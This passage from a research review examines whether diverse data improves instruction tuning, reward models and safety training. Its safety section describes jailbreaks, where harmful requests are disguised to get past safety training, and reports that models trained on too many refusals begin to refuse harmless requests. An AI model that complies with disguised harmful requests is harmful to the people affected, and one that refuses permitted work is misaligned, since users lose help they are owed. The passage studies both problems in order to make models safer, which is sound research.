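None of the diversity methods clearly beat random selection on UltraChat. Their win rates ranged from 53% to 58%, against 57% for random selection. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the one-point gains could easily be noise, and the four-point loss with LLaMA embeddings is only weak evidence of harm. On the five other benchmarks, selection with LLaMA embeddings averaged slightly higher than random selection (23.3 against 22.6).

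UltraChat was more diverse than Alpaca by log determinant distance. Pandia and colleagues found that random draws stay close to a pool's proportions, so a random sample from a diverse pool is already diverse, and a selection method can add little. The method may still change the data in other ways, such as by favoring short responses, and those changes can make the model worse without adding diversity to offset the harm.

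Wang and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates and then choosing examples at random may be enough for varied datasets. They also suggest using the diversity score to decide how much data to keep, because a repetitive dataset can lose more examples without hurting the model. That would be a more modest use of the score than choosing examples, and the evidence for it comes from only four datasets.

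### Two diversity methods against five random draws

A single random baseline's result depends partly on chance, so Xia and colleagues trained five for each comparison. They selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples from 16 sources, and from about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT in the WildChat dataset. Two of the six selection methods they tested select for diversity. DiverseEvol trains a model on a random starting set, adds the examples farthest from that set in the model's embedding space, and repeats. ZIP selects data that compresses poorly, because repetitive text compresses well.

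The table shows averages over reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following tests.

| Pool and base model | Random: average (range) | DiverseEvol | ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 58.11 (57.04–59.26) | 59.58 | 58.76 |
| OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | 53.00 (51.64–54.01) | 53.45 | 52.89 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 59.16 (58.52–59.55) | 59.70 | 60.50 |
| WildChat, Llama-3-8B | 53.35 (52.79–54.35) | 52.06 | 54.59 |

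The diversity methods did worse than the random average in only two of the eight comparisons, one of them by 0.11, although the paper's subtitle is "Random Selection is Almost All You Need". In four comparisons they beat the best of the five random draws, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such results. The four methods that select for quality beat the random average in only 3 of 16 comparisons.

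Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their test appears to have pooled scores from different benchmarks. Scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one can differ by more than 40 points, so a test that ranks all the scores together would be unlikely to detect a method that added one point to each. The result is therefore weak evidence against diversity. Still, the gains were small and took a lot of computing time. DiverseEvol took five to seven days on eight high-end processors, and ZIP took about a week to select 50,000 examples.

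The one clear loss, when DiverseEvol selected WildChat data for Llama, came mostly from coding. The model scored 33.5 on HumanEval, while models trained on randomly selected data averaged 49.0. It also had the best instruction-following score in its group, with 47.9 on strict IFEval against a random average of 42.0. Coding was also worse with 50,000 examples (38.8 against 50.6). This selection is therefore worse for a general assistant, but better for a developer who cares only about following precise instructions. At 10,000 examples, all eight diversity-selected models beat the random average on strict IFEval.

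Xia and colleagues had to simplify DiverseEvol, because a table of distances between a million examples would need over a terabyte of memory. The original method adds one example at a time and updates the distances after each addition. Their version picked all the examples for a round at once, so it could select two nearly identical examples if both were far from everything already chosen. They acknowledge that the change may have weakened the method.

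They also added diversity to the methods that select for quality, by sorting OpenHermes into clusters and taking the best-scoring examples from each. This improved six of eight results, in one case from 47.59 to 52.52, but none of the six reached the random average. Clustering seems to have offset some of the harm from flawed quality scores, which supports the researchers' view that diversity matters in a mixed pool, but the results give a developer no reason to prefer either method to random selection.

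### A similarity filter across four pools

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested whether selection methods work outside the conditions their inventors had tried. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, an 88,000-example version of FLAN, and 196,000 instructions that ChatGPT had made harder. They compared over 60 configurations on four benchmarks, always with LLaMA-7B.

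DEITA, the only one of the four methods with a diversity step, was also the only one that consistently beat random selection on length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates. Selecting by ChatGPT's ratings, response length or difficulty sometimes beat random selection and sometimes lost to it, depending on the pool and the number of examples. The difficulty-based method was the best of the four on 5,000 Dolly examples and the worst on 10,000.

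This finding favors diversity, though DEITA also selects for quality and complexity, and the experiment did not test its similarity filter separately. DEITA's lead over random selection shrank by nearly 15% between 5,000 and 10,000 examples. To save money, the researchers used only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, which gives a single win rate a standard error of almost three percentage points. They also had to change the filter's threshold because the default left too few examples in some cases, so DEITA's settings evidently need adjusting between pools.

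The best selections differed by benchmark, so a claim that selecting for diversity helped or hurt needs to name the benchmark. Random selection came last by a wide margin on MMLU but was competitive on a broader set of similar tests. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, but their results were only weakly correlated at 1,000 examples, and the correlation was close to negative at the largest size. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the full dataset beat every subset.

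One of Diddee and Ippolito's controls suggests that the selection methods find useful examples. They removed every example that any method had selected at the largest size, then drew random samples from the rest. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most tests. But the cost of selection was hard to justify. Running DEITA on Alpaca cost about $34 in rented hardware, while training on the entire dataset cost about $16. For Dolly and FLAN, selection also cost more than training on the full dataset.

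### Equal shares from every source

The largest of the broad tests, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), provides less evidence about diversity than its scale suggests. It selected up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million, drawn from the unfiltered sources of the instruction dataset Tulu 2. Most of the methods it tested did worse than random selection, but none of them is designed to maximise diversity. They rank examples by how predictable the text is, how difficult it is, or how closely it matches a target task.

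The closest test of diversity compares two ways of sampling at random. Unbalanced sampling draws from the pool as it is, and most of the pool comes from FLAN and OpenOrca. Balanced sampling takes an equal number of examples from each source until the smaller ones run out, so the sources are more evenly represented and their entropy would be higher. With 326,000 examples, balancing raised the average over seven benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.5. In three other settings, including one with the newer Tulu 3 sources, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points.

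Balancing the sources never lowered the average score, but it lowered some individual benchmark scores. On TydiQA, which asks questions in many languages, the balanced sample scored 2.0 to 4.6 points lower in all four settings. AlpacaEval win rates rose sharply with the Tulu 2 pool, from 33.9% to 43.2% in the largest comparison, and fell slightly with Tulu 3. Balancing the Tulu 2 pool also reduces the share of FLAN, whose academic tasks have little in common with AlpacaEval's instructions. The gain may therefore come more from including less FLAN than from having an even mixture.

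### Outliers and noise

K-center selection, the approach behind the K-Center-Greedy strategy that Yang and colleagues tested, is particularly at risk of picking garbled text. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that k-center selection often picks single examples far from the rest of the data.

Suppose a pool has eight ordinary examples at positions 0 to 7 on a line and two garbled ones at −40 and 50. Starting from 0, K-Center-Greedy picks 50, then −40. Two of its first three picks are garbled, whereas a random draw of three would contain 0.6 garbled examples on average.

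How much this matters depends on how clean the data pool is. Yang and colleagues removed short outliers before selecting data, which may be why k-center selection slightly outperformed random selection on LLaMA. Their distance filter did not outperform random selection.

Adding a mild limit on similarity to a measure of usefulness is less risky, because the limit only removes repetition. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) scores each training example by how much it helps a model answer difficult questions when placed in the prompt as a demonstration. It draws those questions from different clusters and rejects examples too similar to ones already chosen. Removing either diversity step lowered performance across the datasets and models tested, though both reduced versions still beat training on all the data.

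### Drift from the intended use

A dataset can become more varied by including prompts that are less like the requests the model will receive. Prompts with unusual words may be an example, which would help explain why Li and colleagues found that token diversity in prompts lowered performance.

The best method in Ivison and colleagues' tests takes a few sample queries for each task and selects the training examples whose representations are closest to them. With 326,000 examples, it averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for the balanced random draw. It goes through the queries in turn and takes the best match for each, so the selection still reflects the variety of the queries, rather than that of the pool.

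Selecting data to match one kind of request can make the model worse at others. When the researchers selected from the Tulu 3 sources using only Arena-Hard prompts as queries, the AlpacaEval win rate rose to 84.5%, the highest in that comparison. But the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, fell to 66.3, against 87.4 for the balanced draw, and the overall average fell from 74.7 to 67.3. A broader selection is therefore safer when a developer does not know what users will ask.

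In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied drift in data written by a language model. They generated training sets at seven levels of diversity for two narrow tasks, answering questions about a long text and completing short stories. To make the question sets less diverse, they replaced some questions with paraphrases of others. For the stories, they varied the number of topics given to the generator. Their diversity score was the ratio of distinct to total five-word sequences. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, one billion and eight billion parameters and measured their loss on real test data.

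According to the abstract, highly diverse generated data has a negative impact, but the results of the main experiment were nearly the reverse. In both tasks, models trained on more diverse generated data had a lower loss. However, the diversity score did not predict how generated data would compare with real data. Every model trained on generated stories did worse than one trained on real stories, even though some of the generated sets were more diverse than the real stories.

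Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift: the generated stories differed systematically from the real ones. They measured the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence rose from 2.45 for the least diverse generated stories to 3.02 for the most diverse, but stayed at about 0.01 or below for the question sets. The prompt for story topics specified as much variety as possible in genre, setting and tone, which may have led the generator away from the ordinary subjects of the real stories.

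Zhu and colleagues' follow-up experiments on question answering, with datasets of different sizes, provide better evidence that diversity itself can hurt. As the generated data became more diverse, the smallest model got worse, while the one-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined. The researchers suggest that small models struggle to fit varied data. When they added generated questions to about 2,200 real ones, the less diverse additions also helped more, particularly for the one-billion-parameter model. These experiments used narrow tasks and measured how well a model predicted reference answers. A model could give a good answer in different words and still have a high loss, so the results are weak evidence of how an assistant would handle open-ended requests.

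### Which failures fit Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. QDIT fits this well, since a moderate weight on coverage improved the model and a very high weight harmed it. K-center selection in a dirty pool also fits, because distance between examples is a reasonable sign that a dataset isn't full of copies, but stops being one when an algorithm maximises it by collecting fragments that resemble nothing else.

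The raw-gradient selection fits Goodhart's law only loosely. The algorithm did reach its target by a shortcut, but the law concerns measures that were informative before anyone optimised for them, and raw-gradient diversity may have been a poor measure from the start. Wang and colleagues showed that diversity of normalised gradients tracked win rates across datasets, but showed no such relationship for raw gradients. This failure would also have been easy to catch before training by comparing the average response length of the selected examples with that of a random sample.

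Zhu and colleagues' stories only partly fit the law, because a higher score still went with better models among the generated sets and was misleading only when those sets were compared with real data. The law does not explain the results on UltraChat, where the random sample had already captured most of the available variety, so selecting for a higher score could add little.

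## Does diverse preference data give a more accurate reward model?

Most of the studies described so far concern SFT data, which has one response per prompt. Preference data has two or more, so it can be diverse in more ways. In a controlled experiment on mathematics, training on more distinct questions gave a better reward model, but the evidence on other kinds of diversity is mixed. None of the studies here correlates a diversity score for preference datasets with the accuracy of reward models trained on them. Wang, Shen and colleagues, for example, scored preference datasets as more diverse than instruction datasets but did not train reward models on them.

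Researchers may call preference data diverse for any of four reasons:

- It has many distinct prompts.
- The responses to each prompt differ from one another.
- It combines several sources, such as chatbot conversations and summaries.
- The annotators (the people or models that choose between responses) disagree with each other.

A preference dataset can have varied prompts, varied responses or disagreement among its labels without having the others. For example, it might have 10,000 distinct prompts but only two nearly identical responses to each. A score computed from the text alone cannot measure disagreement, because that depends on the labels.

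### More questions or more solutions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a reward model on preferences and then using it to train an assistant. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model for mathematics learns more from new questions or from extra solutions to the same questions. In one series of datasets, they used all 11,000 of their questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from one eighth of the total to all of them.

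The two series can be compared at 55,000 examples, where one has all 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and the other has 1,375 questions with 40 solutions each.

To test a reward model, the researchers had a chatbot write several solutions to each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The reward model scored them all, and its top choice counted as the answer, a method called best-of-N selection. At every training size, reward models trained on more questions picked better answers than those trained on more solutions per question. The gap was wider when they chose from 64 solutions than from 4.

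This is fairly good evidence of causation, because the questions came from one collection and the comparison holds the number of examples fixed. A likely explanation is that the reward model has to score solutions to questions that weren't in its training data, and a fortieth solution to the same training question mostly repeats mistakes already in the other thirty-nine.

However, "diversity" here is only a count of questions, so adding 1,000 paraphrases would raise it as much as adding 1,000 new problems. The experiment also can't show that one diversity score is better than another, since most measures of coverage would rise with the number of questions.

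Because mathematics problems have right answers, Hou and colleagues trained the reward model to classify each solution as correct or incorrect. They used preference pairs only for tasks without a definite answer, so the result may not carry over to preferences about tone or helpfulness. Picking a correct answer from 64 candidates is also a different test from ranking held-out pairs.

### The opposite result for assistants

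Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*. They asked how to divide a fixed annotation budget between prompts and responses. They took prompts with two responses each from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and had two other language models write up to two more responses to each prompt. An existing reward model then ranked the responses.

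They trained assistants, not reward models, on this data using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate only the top-ranked response, while Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) also trains it to favor each response over all those ranked below it. They then scored the finished assistants with a separate reward model. Each dataset in the table has 48,000 responses in total.

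| Method and base model | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses each | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| SFT, OPT-1.3B | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| SFT, LLaMA-7B | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

In every row, fewer prompts with more responses to each produced a better assistant. Four responses per prompt also beat two in all four comparisons when the researchers repeated the experiment with an eighth as much data.

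The datasets in the table have the same number of responses but contain 24,000, 48,000 and 72,000 pairs, because two responses to a prompt make one pair and four make six. PRO learns from the whole ranking, so it had three times as many comparisons in the last column as in the first.

SFT doesn't train on comparisons but still gained 1.50 points with LLaMA-7B and 2.43 with OPT-1.3B, probably because the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. This is an effect of quality, and a developer could get it by generating many similar responses and keeping the best. The reward models that ranked the training data and graded the assistants came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so they may also favor the same kinds of responses. GPT-4's comparisons ranked the LLaMA assistants in the same order, so this overlap is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

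The two studies are compatible. Song and colleagues went from two responses per prompt to four, while Hou and colleagues went from five to 40, a range where an extra response probably adds less. The studies also trained different models: a reward model, which has to score responses to unfamiliar prompts, and an assistant, which may need clearer examples of a good answer if it can already answer most prompts.

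Hou and colleagues saw a similar split, and recommend collecting as many and as diverse prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for training the assistant. When they trained an assistant with a finished reward model, sampling four responses per prompt instead of one improved most results, but training on more prompts soon stopped helping.

### A score for prompt diversity

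Song and colleagues thought that prompts might have seemed less useful because simply counting them ignores repetition. They therefore proposed a score for prompt diversity:

$$d = r\, m^{p}$$

where m is the number of prompts and r is their n-gram ratio, the share of two-token runs that are distinct. The exponent p makes each additional prompt count for less. The researchers set it to 0.5, which gives the square root of m.

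They trained OPT-1.3B on 24 datasets with between 1,500 and 36,000 prompts and report a linear relationship between the score and the assistant's reward. For PRO, a straight line predicting reward from the score had a mean squared error of 0.000028, compared with 0.00012 for one using the number of prompts. They give no correlation coefficient.

The better fit is weak evidence about the effect of diversity. The assistant's reward rose quickly as the first prompts were added and then levelled off. A square root follows the same pattern, so it will fit such results better than the plain number of prompts does, whatever the prompts contain. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the square root of m alone, which would be fairer and would show whether the count of distinct token runs adds anything.

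The exponent is also a problem for prediction. Song and colleagues chose 0.5 by hand, and the alternative they describe is to train models on datasets of several sizes and find the exponent that best fits the results. A developer who did this would have to train the models before computing the score meant to predict how they turn out.

One of their experiments does hold the number of prompts fixed. Starting from 6,000 prompts, they added another 6,000, either at random or by choosing prompts that shared few two-token runs with a sample of the existing ones. The diversity score was 18.86 with random prompts and 19.75 with chosen ones. The difference is small. Dividing each score by the square root of 12,000 gives distinct runs as a share of the total, which rose from about 17.2% to 18.0%.

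| Method | Responses per prompt | Random addition | Diverse addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | 2 | 52.78 | 52.85 |
| PRO | 3 | 53.91 | 54.55 |
| PRO | 4 | 55.30 | 55.50 |
| SFT | 2 | 52.25 | 51.81 |
| SFT | 3 | 53.60 | 54.47 |
| SFT | 4 | 55.06 | 55.20 |

The average gain was 0.25 points, and one of the six results was worse. This is weak evidence that the score is a useful guide to training assistants. The study did not measure reward-model accuracy, so it provides no evidence that the score predicts it.

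### Pairs that are too alike

A pair of responses to the same prompt is less informative when the two are similar in quality or in wording, though the reason is different in each case.

If two responses are almost equally good, annotators have trouble telling which is better. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe this with a simple formula. If Δ is the true difference in quality and β is the annotator's skill, then

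$$P(\text{correct label}) = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

where σ is the logistic function. With β = 1, an annotator labels a pair correctly 88% of the time when the difference is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. A dataset full of close pairs therefore has labels that are little better than coin tosses.

Making the responses more varied in quality has the same effect on the labels as finding better annotators. Suppose the quality of responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β is again 1. Annotators would label about 67.5% of random pairs correctly. Doubling either the standard deviation or β would raise this to about 77.8%.

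Sun and colleagues therefore tried pairing responses to different prompts. If quality has a variance of s² among responses to one prompt, and the average quality of different prompts has a variance of t², the difference between two responses has a variance of

$$2s^2 \ \text{ within a prompt, and } \ 2s^2 + 2t^2 \ \text{ across prompts}$$

Cross-prompt pairs are therefore further apart on average, and easier to label.

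The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from six language models. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with errors that followed the formula, and the researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels. They then used the original reward model to score the responses that the new models chose. Models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose higher-scoring responses than models trained on ordinary pairs.

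To find out why, they generated ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Ordinary comparisons between middle-ranked responses often produced reward models that were useless for choosing responses. Switching to cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal with the middle-ranked responses, but much less with the best and worst. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data often has this problem.

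These results partly follow from the set-up. The simulated annotator was designed to make more mistakes on close pairs, so those pairs were bound to train worse models. It is reasonable to assume that annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. But in the simulation, comparing a recipe with a tax answer was also no harder than comparing two recipes with the same difference in quality, and human annotators may find it harder.

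The same prompts and responses can be used to build a dataset that pairs responses within prompts or one that pairs them across prompts. A diversity score computed without regard to pairing would be the same for both datasets, even though one trains a better reward model. To distinguish them, a score would have to measure the difference within each pair, and measuring a difference in quality requires a good reward model.

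Similarity in wording matters for another reason. For the standard reward-model loss, the gradient for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l\big)$$

where r_w and r_l are their scores. If the model represents the two responses almost identically, the two gradients nearly cancel and the pair barely changes the model. With exact copies they cancel completely.

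In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested whether avoiding pairs of similar responses makes reward models more accurate. They embedded both responses in each pair, kept the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8, and compared reward models trained on these pairs with models trained on the same number of random pairs. Dissimilar pairs often improved held-out accuracy for a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more.

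Larger models may be better at detecting small differences. Some of the most useful pairs are nearly identical in wording, such as two solutions that differ only in one wrong digit. An embedding would probably place those two solutions close together, so a filter that keeps only pairs with dissimilar wording would discard such pairs.

### Mixing sources

*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on a mixture of five sources of preference data with models trained on each source separately. The sources were Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data, conversations from OpenAssistant, answers to questions from WebGPT, and summaries.

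The effect of mixing preference data on accuracy depended on model size. With 1.4 billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture was less accurate on every source than the best model trained on a single source. With 7 billion, it beat the best single-source model on OpenAssistant, WebGPT and the summaries, and it trailed by less on helpfulness and harmlessness than it had at the smaller size. The mixture also contains more data than any one source, so the improvements can't be credited to variety alone.

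Mixing did more damage to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score difference between two responses implies a probability that one is better. If a model is 90% confident about each of 100 pairs but ranks only 75 of them correctly, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error sorts pairs into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

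where n_b is the number of pairs in band b and n is the total. Reward models trained on the mixture generally had a higher calibration error than single-source models, even when their accuracy was similar.

The researchers could reduce the error without changing the data. Their training method, MORE, adjusts the weight of each source during training so that the peculiarities of any one source have less influence. The table shows results on helpfulness and harmlessness.

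| Base model | Accuracy: plain mixture | Accuracy: MORE | Calibration error: plain mixture | Calibration error: MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.79% | 64.32% | 0.0177 | 0.0109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 66.61% | 65.87% | 0.0145 | 0.0078 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72.40% | 72.32% | 0.0284 | 0.0143 |

Zeng and colleagues then used each reward model to choose the best of four responses and trained an assistant on the chosen ones. GPT-4 preferred the assistants trained on MORE's choices in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the other assistants in 32% to 34%, even though MORE's reward models were slightly less accurate on held-out pairs. This accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how useful a reward model is.

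Low calibration error can be misleading too. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset written and labelled by language models, calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Wrong labels move a model's predicted probabilities closer to 50%, and a model that predicts 50% for every pair can have zero calibration error.

Shen and colleagues also compared four preference datasets on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, regardless of the number of training examples. Adding examples from the same dataset did not improve most of these results. A single diversity score ranks datasets in one order, so it could not have predicted the best dataset for all three categories. Similarity between paired responses did not determine the best dataset either, since HH-RLHF had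 far more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback but was still better for reasoning.

### When annotators disagree

Some disagreement among annotators comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste. The agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors, for example, doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from each.

Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A over response B, and someone then reverses a random share q of the labels. The share of labels that favor A becomes

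$$p' = p(1-q)+(1-p)q$$

If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped (q = 30%), a 90% majority for A shrinks to 66% and a 60% majority shrinks to 54%. Most labels still favor A in both cases, so with enough data a reward model can learn the right order, though with less confidence.

When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in their four datasets, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. The researchers call the datasets extremely robust to noise, but these percentages overstate the robustness because guessing already ranks half of all pairs correctly. For example, a model that kept 78.9% of a best accuracy of 70% would be about 55% accurate.

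Differences in taste are harder to deal with than random errors. If 60% of annotators like short answers and 40% like long ones, a standard reward model will learn to favor short answers for everyone. Hiring more annotators with the same mix of tastes would only make this outcome more certain. The model gives each response a single score, so it can adapt to a user's taste only if the prompt reveals it.

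Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can identify which response best suits a prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 requests, varying the style in five ways, including how formal, concise and technical the response was. Language models then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

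The best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It picked the most suitable of four responses about 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It ranked fewer pairs correctly in writing (67.69%) and reasoning (65.85%) than in chat (73.10%) and safety (73.24%).

The low scores show that current reward models often miss what a particular user wants, but they don't show that narrow training data is the cause. Zhou and Li tested finished models, which differ in architecture and training method as well as in data. To test whether diverse preference data helps, one could train the same model twice on equal amounts of data, once with prompts that ask for a single style and once with prompts that ask for many, and then run both versions on RMGAP.

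## Does diverse training data make a model safer?

Covering more kinds of request in safety training usually makes a model safer, mainly because the added examples cover a kind of request the data lacked. Researchers have shown this by adding and removing whole categories of training examples. None of the studies here correlates a diversity score for safety data with the safety of the assistant trained on it, although one makes a similar comparison for programs that detect bad behaviour.

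### What safety tests measure

The simplest measure of safety is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, which some papers call the attack success rate. A model could score perfectly by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, uses prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The model's behavior on kinds of requests absent from its training data also matters, since no developer can list every harmful request in advance.

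A diversity score could predict one of these outcomes but not another. Suppose a dataset contains thousands of varied harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. It would get a high diversity score, and a model trained on it might refuse nearly every harmful request. But the model might also refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, because the dataset has no examples of them.

Even alignment tests with similar aims often rank models differently. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) compared OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations, covering behaviour such as deception, flattery and factual errors. The average Spearman correlation between evaluations was only 0.107, so a single diversity score is unlikely to predict results on all of them.

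### A few hundred refusals

LIMA's safety test was too small to show what effect the 13 toxic or malicious prompts in its training data had. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran a more informative experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA and one of Falcon, another open model, on 20,000 examples from Alpaca plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into instructions and wrote safe responses, mostly refusals.

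Without any safety data, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make its responses much less harmful, as measured by a reward model trained to score harm. The model didn't become noticeably less helpful. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 30% without safety data and 31% to 34% with it, a difference well within the margin of error for 300 instructions.

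The model began to over-refuse as the safety data grew. With 2,000 safety examples, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few prompts like those in XSTest. If so, the dataset needed a different kind of example, and more refusals of harmful requests would not have helped.

These results mostly concern the amount of safety data. The researchers drew all the examples at random from one source, so a larger sample also covered more topics, and the experiment can't separate the effect of sample size from the effect of topic coverage.

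Another of their experiments varied the form of the requests. They trained models on the original questions, on the same requests rewritten as instructions, or on an even mixture of the two. Models trained on questions obeyed unsafe instructions more often than models trained on instructions. The mixture and the instructions alone both gave relatively safe models, so the benefit seems to come from including instructions rather than from mixing the two forms. A score that counts topics would barely distinguish the three datasets, because they contain the same requests in different forms.

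### Direct and disguised requests

Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests. Users can also disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, a technique called jailbreaking. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a safety dataset with four types of example: direct and disguised requests, each either harmful or harmless. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones but receive normal answers.

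The researchers removed refusals from 300,000 general examples, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these examples together with different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture had 50,000 examples of each type. The table gives percentages, and lower is better in every column. The last column uses jailbreaks from a separate collection.

| Safety data added | Harmful direct requests answered | Harmful disguised requests answered | Harmless disguised requests refused | Jailbreaks from elsewhere answered |
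|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 | 66.0 |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 | 43.7 |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Harmful, direct and disguised | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 36.7 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 54.8 | 44.3 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

Each type of training data mostly improved behaviour on the matching type of request. Training on direct requests almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests but left the model answering 57.5% of the disguised ones. Training on harmful requests alone made it refuse over half of the harmless disguised requests. Only the mixture of all four types did well on every test. (Its slightly worse result on direct requests, 3.1% against 1.9%, amounts to two prompts out of 159.)

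More surprisingly, the last column shows that harmless examples also made the model better at refusing harmful requests. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests answered 44.3% of the jailbreaks from other sources. Adding disguised harmless requests cut this to 16.0%. A model trained only on harmful requests in disguise can learn to refuse anything written in that style, without identifying what the user wants. This shortcut would fail on jailbreaks written in another style. Harmless examples in the same style force the model to tell requests apart by their content.

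The larger mixtures probably also contained more examples, so part of the improvement may come from size. But size is a poor explanation for why the two types of disguised requests together gave 16.0% and the two types of harmful requests gave 36.7%. Each combination has two of the four types, so the datasets were probably about equal in size.

More data did help in a separate test. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time. This is far more than the few hundred Bianchi and colleagues recommend, probably because the WildJailbreak tests include disguised requests and count over-refusals as failures.

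Combining sources did not guarantee safety. The researchers also trained a model on a mixture of three existing public safety datasets, and it answered 66.0% of harmful direct requests, compared with 59.1% for the model trained without safety data. They suggest that the public data, which is partly preference data, taught the model responses that were better than an alternative but still not good.

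*WildTeaming at Scale* credits WildJailbreak's success partly to its diversity and wide coverage. The researchers computed diversity scores for sets of attack prompts but did not test whether those scores predict a trained model's safety. The evidence that diversity helps comes from the dataset's four types of example. A score computed from the prompts alone would probably miss the most important difference between these types, because harmful and harmless disguised requests look alike.

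### More categories of harm

*TRIDENT* (2025) more directly tested whether covering more harmful topics makes a model safer. It compared safety data from two categories of harm with data drawn at random from 14, using only prompts of 20 to 50 tokens so that the wording in both datasets was similarly varied. Training on either dataset made Llama-3.1-8B safer. The model trained on two categories did somewhat better on those two but worse on the others.

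Covering more categories therefore helps, but with somewhat weaker results in each category when the dataset's size is fixed. The experiment doesn't test whether the broad data would help with a fifteenth category. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they may have resembled the training data more closely than real users' requests would.

### STAR-1 and its untested diversity rule

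In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) made diversity an explicit rule for building a safety dataset of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a response to each, reasoning from a written safety policy. GPT-4o rated the results, and only 2,368 examples got full marks for safety, relevance and accuracy.

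The diversity rule reduced these to 1,000. Let p_s(x) be the share of the dataset that comes from the same source as example x, and p_c(x) the share in the same category of harm. The discard score is

$$P(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

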